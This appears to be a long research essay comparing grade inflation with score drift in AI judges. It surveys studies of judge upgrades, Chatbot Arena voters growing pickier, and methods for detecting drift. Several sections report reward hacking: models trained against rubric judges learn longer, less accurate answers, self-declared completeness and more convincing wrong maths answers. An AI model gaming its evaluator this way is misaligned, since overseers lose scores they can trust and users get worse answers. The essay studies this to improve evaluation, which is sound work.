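By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. This estimate is conservative because a credit counted as false only if every panel member rejected it. The rise was similar in repeat runs with models two and four times as large.

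Training did actually improve the answers somewhat. In the same run, the panel's own score for them rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 while the training judge's score kept rising. Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

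The panel also makes mistakes. The researchers compared all the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers, using an accuracy scale from 0 to 100. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored about 80 and the weak judge about 75. The inflation in the table can be much larger than this gap of roughly five points on ordinary answers because training selects the answers that a judge overrates.

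This is further evidence that scores can rise faster than an outside reference, but it counts against the prediction that checking single verdicts will find little wrong. Many of these errors were obvious on inspection. In about a third of them, the criterion had two parts and the answer covered only one.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained two models by different methods, and a judge gave them similar scores on science questions, 0.830 and 0.894. The researchers then searched for answers that described themselves as correct or complete, and had the same judge regrade those answers with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone. The search flagged 75% of the first model's answers and under 2% of the second's. Regrading lowered the first model's overall score to 0.404 and the second's to 0.889.

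### Correct verdicts on worse answers

The second failure in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* is harder to find. The paper compares answers to 500 questions from the original medical model and the version trained with the strong judge. The panel judged each pair of answers both with and without the rubric. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The same three models made both comparisons, so a careless training judge can't explain the reversal.

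Without the rubric, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted material. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of "include" criteria the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

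This result is the closest that AI training research has come to showing drift without identifiable error. An auditor who checks whether an answer lists three symptoms will find that it does, and could check most of the rubric this way without finding a mistake. The result supports the prediction that checks of single verdicts will find little wrong.

The parallel is imperfect because grade inflation usually involves a falling cut-off, while this rubric never changed. Instead, training changed the answers until a high score no longer indicated a good answer. Something similar would happen at a university if students learned to write essays that met every criterion in a marking scheme but that nobody wanted to read.

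The size of the drop in quality is less certain. The researchers told the panel to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which counts against the trained model's style. Doctors or patients might care more about completeness. On questions from HealthBench, the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the original's, compared with 1.02 points in the table. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

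A stronger judge reduces this failure but doesn't eliminate it. On medical questions, one panel member's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 points with the strong one. The researchers suggest adding criteria that penalize specific faults but did not test this.

### Checking a judge against an answer key

Apart from the comparison with human experts, all the references so far are other AI judges. In mathematics, researchers can use an answer key instead. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model write answers to school-level maths problems and judge them without a key, then trained it to produce answers more like those it accepted than those it rejected. Zhou used the key only to check the results.

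The share of answers that a judge passes is

pass rate = accuracy × acceptance of right answers + (1 − accuracy) × acceptance of wrong answers

Before training, 20.9% of the answers were right. The judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones, or about 72% overall. After two rounds of training, it accepted 94%, but only 20.2% of all the answers were right.

Zhou tested whether the judge had become more lenient by having a frozen copy of the original judge score earlier and later answers to 128 sampled questions. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Since the judge hadn't changed, the wrong answers must have become more convincing. The inflation came from training against the judge, because when Zhou trained the model on the answer key instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed.

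This is perhaps the clearest support for the prediction that scores will rise without a matching rise in an outside reference, because style doesn't affect an answer key. But these errors are identifiable, as the unmet criteria are, since anyone who works through the problem will find them.

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer, then accept that answer only if it matches the judge's own. With this as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audit sample, across three runs of two rounds each. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, so it had been accepting errors it was able to catch.

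Zhou attributes this to the judge anchoring on the answer in front of it. Senior examiners in Vidal Rodeiro's experiment similarly stayed close to the original marks when they could see them. When the judge had to write down its own solution first, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could still see the model's answer. When it was told to recompute the answer but didn't have to commit to one first, it still accepted 72%.

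The remedy prevents inflation but doesn't improve the model, and accuracy stayed roughly flat. It requires a question with one right answer and a judge that can find that answer, which rules out most essays and much medical advice. On programming tasks, the smallest judge did slightly worse with the remedy because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

Zhou also designed the main experiment to leave plenty of room for inflation. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so Zhou kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length. In a test where the model could reason and started with 84% of its answers right, the gap was only about 9 points. When Zhou repeated the low-accuracy experiment with a model from another developer, scores inflated in only three of five runs.

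### What happens when every answer scores 5

Suppose all four answers in a group score 5 out of 5. Each score equals the group's average, so each answer's advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from that question, even if one answer is excellent and another barely adequate.

A near-tie has a different effect. If the scores are 5, 5, 5 and 4.9, the advantages are about +0.6 for the first three answers and −1.7 for the last. They would be the same if the last answer had scored 1, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. If the 0.1 difference is just noise in the judge's scoring, the model is trained on noise. Harvard's honours cut-off of 3.989 has a similar effect on students, for whom one A- can count for more than thirty A's.

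In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often all the answers in a group tied with the same score. They used 100 fixed questions and a model that alternated between learning to answer and learning to write rubrics. These ties occurred on 32% of questions at step 200, 27 to 29% between steps 400 and 800, and 44% at step 1,000. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the model's average on outside tests rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. Some of the ties may have been fair, since the answers themselves could have become alike.

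Ties on single criteria are more common still. *RuACT* (2026) examined about 123,000 cases in which a judge applied one criterion to a group of medical answers. In 36% of cases every answer met the criterion, and in 25% none did. Either way, the criterion has no effect on which answers training reinforces. *MetaRubric* explains that a judge's mistakes can add to the problem, because an answer credited for something it omits can tie with one that includes it, or even beat it.

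The evidence therefore only partly supports the prediction about bunching. Scores do reach the top, and in Yang and colleagues' medical experiment the training score averaged 98% over the last 200 steps. But the cases where no answer met the criterion have no parallel in grade inflation. They come from criteria that are too hard for the model, and a more lenient judge might make those criteria more useful for training.

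### A judge that improved along with its model

If a judge can no longer tell a model's answers apart, a developer can train the judge too, but this risks reinforcing the judge's faults.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early attempt, had a model write answers, judge them, and then judge its own judgments, and trained it to prefer the better ones. The researchers had to add a length control because training on AI feedback otherwise made the answers much longer. The model's verdicts came to correlate better with those of people and of a strong AI judge, without additional human feedback. But a correlation stays the same if every score rises by a point, so this is evidence of how well the judge ranked answers, not of how lenient it was.

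Chu and colleagues provide the best evidence that such loops need not go wrong. They retrained their judge in every round and tested it on RM-Bench, an outside benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The judge's accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Most of the gain came from hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, whereas it should have fallen if the judge had been learning to reward polish over substance.

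The answering model also benefited, and kept improving through ten rounds. With a frozen judge, it did about as well for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 4.4 points lower on open-ended tasks and 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers. Chu and colleagues think the model had reached the point where the frozen judge could no longer tell good answers from bad ones. If they are right, the levelling off is what the prediction about bunched scores implies for learning.

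The judge probably avoided reinforcing its own biases because its training data excluded its own rankings, but the labels that replaced them were far from perfect. In half of the training pairs, Chu and colleagues labeled an answer assembled from solved subtasks as better than a single attempt. An outside AI judge agreed with only 21% of these labels in the first round, though agreement passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80%. The other half of the data was most reliable at the start. Its labels ranked answers from the model trained to solve tasks above answers from the model trained to write tasks, and the outside judge agreed with 88% of them in the first round.

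None of this shows that the judge was equally strict throughout. Chu and colleagues trained it only on the difference between two answers' scores, and RM-Bench checks only which of two answers scores higher, so an equal rise in every score would have changed neither the training signal nor the benchmark result. Scoring the same set of answers with the judge from each round would have revealed such a rise.

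## When the judge is replaced or gains experience

Scores can also drift when the work stays the same but the judge changes, either because a developer replaces an AI judge or because human judges gain experience.

### Three ways an upgrade can change the scores

Many developers assume that newer AI judges are harsher. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang tested this by having older and newer versions of three openly available models score the same proposals for machine-learning research. In simplified form, they describe a judge's score as

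score = g(w₁ × soundness + w₂ × evidence + w₃ × novelty + b)

Here b is the judge's overall leniency, the weights w are how much each quality counts, and g converts the total into a mark on the rating scale. If only b rises, every score goes up but the order of the proposals stays the same. If the weights change, a novel proposal with thin evidence may overtake a careful but ordinary one. If g becomes flatter, good and bad proposals get nearly the same mark.

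Each upgrade mainly produced a different one of these changes:

| Upgrade | Average score | Gap between sound and flawed proposals, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 standard deviations more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

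The new Qwen looks like a grader whose cut-off has fallen, since a developer who kept the old pass mark would now pass more proposals. But some of this leniency was probably a correction, because the old version had scored sound proposals too low and the new one was much better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones.

Gemma's average does not show how much the order changed. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.

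After a routine update, Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score. Grades at Harvard took decades to bunch this tightly. The change would have been hard to notice from Mistral's comments, because it still wrote specific reasons for each score. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so it could still tell them apart, but its scores no longer reflected the difference. Rewording the instructions restored some of the spread, and the same update did not cause scores to collapse this way on code reviews.

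Recalibration, which uses a formula to convert scores from one judge's scale to the other's, can undo a uniform shift. But it fails if the old judge gave two proposals a 6 and the new one gives them a 5 and an 8, because no formula can convert a 6 to both scores. The developer then has to rescore the old work or keep the old judge. If nearly everything gets the same score, recalibration can't recover the missing differences, and Zhang and Yang recommend not using the new judge at all.

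Even for Qwen, recalibration corrected the average score better than it corrected individual scores. A formula fitted to 40 or more proposals typically removed over three quarters of the average difference between versions. But a formula fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how much each proposal's score changed. A developer could therefore restore the old pass rate this way but still pass different proposals than before.

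Giving both versions the same background facts about each proposal barely narrowed the gap either, so the new judges don't seem to differ mainly in what they know.

The assumption that newer models are harsher judges was wrong for Qwen, although in a later test GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4. It is unclear from these results whether standards drift in response to selection pressure, because the study did not measure what the models' developers had selected for.

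The upgrades also show the limits of relative verdicts. Passing the best 30% of proposals protects against a judge that becomes more generous overall, but not against one that ranks the proposals differently. Some of the turnover in the table is noise, since a judge that scores the same proposals twice won't pick exactly the same top 30%. Still, the upgrades changed the selection by 12, 35 and 14 percentage points more than a second scoring by the same version did. Asking a judge to choose between two answers doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues found that the weakest judge reversed 32% of its choices when they swapped the order of the answers, and that some of the strongest reversed 12 to 15%.

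### People who became harder to please

Human judges can change without anyone replacing them. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous chatbots, and vote for one, a tie, or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed.

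"Both are bad" is an absolute verdict. A visitor who judges the two answers to have qualities q₁ and q₂ will choose it if

the larger of q₁ and q₂ < r

where r is the lowest quality the visitor will accept. Choosing the better answer depends only on which of q₁ and q₂ is larger.

For the same pair of chatbots, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a period average of 17.1%. The rise appears in every way of comparing the voters:

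| What the comparison holds fixed | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
| --- | --- |
| Pair of chatbots | 1.71 points |
| Pair of chatbots, 2024 only | 1.91 points |
| Pair of chatbots and voter | 1.90 points |
| The same voter judging the same pair at least a month apart | 2.30 points |
| Pair of chatbots, each voter's first vote only | 1.25 points per month of arrival |

The ranking held steady in 2024, the period with the most votes. The stronger chatbot won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend up or down. Its share had fallen somewhat in the first months of 2023, but there were few votes then. This is good evidence that comparisons can preserve a ranking while the level moves, as predicted, at least when the judges are people.

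The rise doesn't seem to come from visitors asking harder questions. It was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, and adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of prompts hardly reduced the overall figure. The rise also appeared in comparisons between chatbots whose published weights can't change, and within the periods between changes to the website. Chen and colleagues couldn't see the text of the prompts, so they can't rule out subtler changes in what people asked.

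They think people judge an answer against the quality of AI they have become used to, which was improving quickly. A typical chatbot on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all the site's votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Visitors' standards seem to have risen about as fast as the chatbots improved.

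First-time voters in 2024 were already harsher than those in 2023, which suggests that they had formed their expectations elsewhere. Seeing a strong chatbot in one round did not make a voter harsher in the next, so the standard probably moves slowly. However, the chatbots' average quality rose almost linearly over these months, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the data as well. The votes also can't show whether people wanted better answers or had learned to spot flaws.

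### Why teachers' standards may not rise with students' work

If people's standards follow the quality of what they see, we might expect teachers to become stricter as students improve. This may not have happened for several reasons, but these are inferences that nobody has tested against each other.

Voting "both are bad" has no consequences for the voter. The chatbot can't complain or give the voter a poor evaluation, and the voter doesn't know which company's product is at stake. An instructor who gives a C may face complaints and poor evaluations, and knows which student the grade could hurt. The freelance website is a useful comparison because the public ratings employers gave there rose even when their private scores were falling.

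Students' work also hasn't improved the way chatbots' work has. The average new college student was probably somewhat weaker than in earlier decades. If instructors get used to the work in front of them, as voters apparently do, their standards would have fallen. The same tendency could then make people harsher towards AI and more lenient towards students.

Essays written with AI's help offer a partial test, since they look better than the essays instructors were used to. In the Texas courses that Chirikov studied, the share of A's rose most where AI could do more of the work. By 2025, instructors' standards had not risen enough to offset the improvement. They may still rise enough, or the pressures against giving low grades may be too strong.

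An AI judge with frozen weights doesn't change its standard as it grades more answers. But developers often train judges on human verdicts, and Chen and colleagues' evidence suggests that answers people accepted in 2023 were more likely to be rejected in 2024. Training data that combines absolute verdicts from both years therefore reflects two different standards.

### Using frozen work to correct the scores

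The drift on Chatbot Arena affected nearly all the chatbots, so researchers can use votes on some of them to correct votes on others. Suppose unchanged pairs of chatbots get "both are bad" on 17% of votes in January and 25% in May. If a new chatbot's pairs get 20% in May, they would have got about 12% by January's standard.

Chen and colleagues checked this on 18 unchanged chatbots with many votes. In pairs that included these chatbots, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and anyone tracking each chatbot separately would have concluded that 17 of the 18 had got worse. For each chatbot, the researchers then estimated the monthly change from pairs without that chatbot and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month. This supports the prediction that an outside reference can restore the level, although a few chatbots still had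 a significant trend.

Chen and colleagues suggest that platforms report both the raw figure and the one corrected for drift. They keep the raw figure because, if users now need better answers, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that.

A company that sees its product's scores fall first has to find out whether the product or the judge has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li uses two alarms. One tracks the scores of new answers, and the other tracks the gap between the judge's scores and human scores on a fixed set of old answers.

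The alarm for the frozen set works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1, and each rescored answer multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap)

where λ is the size of the bet and the gap is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The wealth grows if the judge has become harsher, and a second series bets that it has become more lenient. With five grading criteria there are ten series, and the alarm sounds when any of them reaches 100. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that a given series ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so the chance of a false alarm from any of the ten is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

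For example, if a judge starts scoring every answer lower by a tenth of the scale, the rescaled gap falls by 0.05. With λ = 1, the wealth grows by about 5% per answer and passes 100 after roughly 95 answers.

Companies commonly run an ordinary significance test on recent scores each time a new score arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. In Li's simulations, this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

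If both alarms sound, Li's method attributes the change to the judge unless the alarm for the product sounded well before the other. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. But the frozen set has to be large enough, and the judge has to rescore it often enough. When the set had 50 answers and the judge rescored one after every 20 new answers, the method detected a small shift towards leniency in only 7% of runs. With 200 frozen answers and one rescored after every five new ones, it detected the same shift in every run on chatbot answers and 83% of runs on summaries.

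Li's method tracks the average gap, so it could miss a change like Gemma's, in which stricter scores for weak work offset more lenient scores for strong work. It also identifies the cause but doesn't correct the scores. The human scores in the frozen set reflect the standard people held when they scored. If users have since become pickier, a judge that still matches those scores will be too lenient for those users, and the company will have to decide which standard it wants.

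### Judges trained on earlier judges' verdicts

The closest parallel to instructors who learn the standard from their colleagues' grades would be an experiment that trains a long series of AI judges, each on the previous judge's scores, and has them all score the same fixed answers. No such experiment appears to have been published. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes it as an open question whether judges that improve through their own improvement loops become more stable or more biased.

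Several experiments come close to this but differ in an important way. Chu and colleagues retrained their judge over many rounds but kept its own rankings out of the data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also describes repeated retraining, but its new judge learns from a larger model that stands in for human raters. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) measures how well models write code more than how well they review it. It found that models retrained for five rounds on AI-written code ended up worse than they started, even when an AI reviewed the code first.

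The early experiment in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* measured how high the judge scored answers over two rounds of training. When the model compared its own verdicts on an answer, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score for the same set of answers, which the original model had written before this training, rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, so the judge had become more lenient.

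The judge's scores rose, but its ranking of answers did not get worse. Its agreement with GPT-4, then a leading model, hardly changed on pairs of answers the researchers had fixed in advance, and rose from 61% to 72% on the pairs the judge itself rated furthest apart. The researchers still list the high scores as a limitation, because answers scored near the maximum became hard to tell apart.

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of whether drift follows pressure. A judge decided whether an answer met each of several criteria, then a copy of the same model checked the judge's reasoning and set the judge's reward. In one version, the copy also answered yes or no to a list of questions, and the reward was the share of yeses. Since the copy changed along with the judge, anything that made the model more inclined to say yes raised the reward. On a fixed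 set of answers that people had checked, the judge's share of yeses rose from 73% to 79% during training, while its accuracy stayed the same.

In the other version, the copy gave a single score from 0 to 4 instead. With only that change, the judge didn't drift towards leniency. Its share of yeses stayed at about 70%, and its accuracy rose by six points. This is fairly strong support for the prediction, though it comes from one model over about a hundred training steps. It also shows that a judge can learn from a copy of itself without becoming more lenient, if the reward doesn't favour leniency.

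With further training, accuracy on the hardest criteria kept rising, but accuracy on the full set fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. Liu and colleagues used the human-checked answers to decide when to stop training, much as Ofqual uses its reference test to check exam grades.

Standards can also shift when nothing is pushing scores up or down. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on reviews from a major AI conference and had it review the next year's papers. They then trained successors on different mixtures of its reviews and the official ones, and tested them all on the same 2,000 papers.

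| Share of AI-written reviews in training | Papers rated 3 | Papers rated 6 | Average difference between reviews of the same paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20.1% | 33.4% | 0.159 |
| 33% | 8.9% | 43.3% | 0.153 |
| 100% | 11.2% | 40.0% | 0.142 |

Weak papers benefited most. Of those that official reviewers had rated 3, the share that got a 5 or 6 rose from 54.7% with only official reviews to 68.5% with only AI-written ones. Nobody had rewarded the model for leniency. A likely explanation is that the first model gave unusual verdicts less often than people do, and its successor learned from reviews in which such verdicts were already rare.

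These results don't fit the simple formula for a chain of judges very well. If official reviews held the standard in place in proportion to their share, a mixture with two thirds official reviews should have moved the ratings much less than one with none, but it moved them at least as much. Reviews did become steadily more similar as the share of AI-written ones grew, and more similar still in a second generation if the previous judge had also trained on them. When the second generation trained only on official reviews, the previous judge's exposure to AI-written ones had little effect on how varied the new reviews were. That is encouraging for developers who can still get human verdicts, but two generations are too few to show where the process would end.

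The experiment also supports the prediction that judges will keep agreeing with one another as their standard moves. With only AI-written reviews, separate reviews of the same paper became about 11% more alike, while the share of ratings that matched an official one fell from 74.6% to 72.5%.

Liu and colleagues tried to enforce agreement directly by rewarding a judge for matching the majority of its own repeated verdicts. Its accuracy on the hardest criteria rose at first but ended four points below where it started. This fits the prediction that agreement won't restore a standard, although the researchers measured accuracy rather than leniency.

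*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) proposes checking each new generation of judges against the same human verdicts and treating a steady fall in agreement as a warning. This would be sensible as long as the developer compares the level of the scores as well as their ranking.
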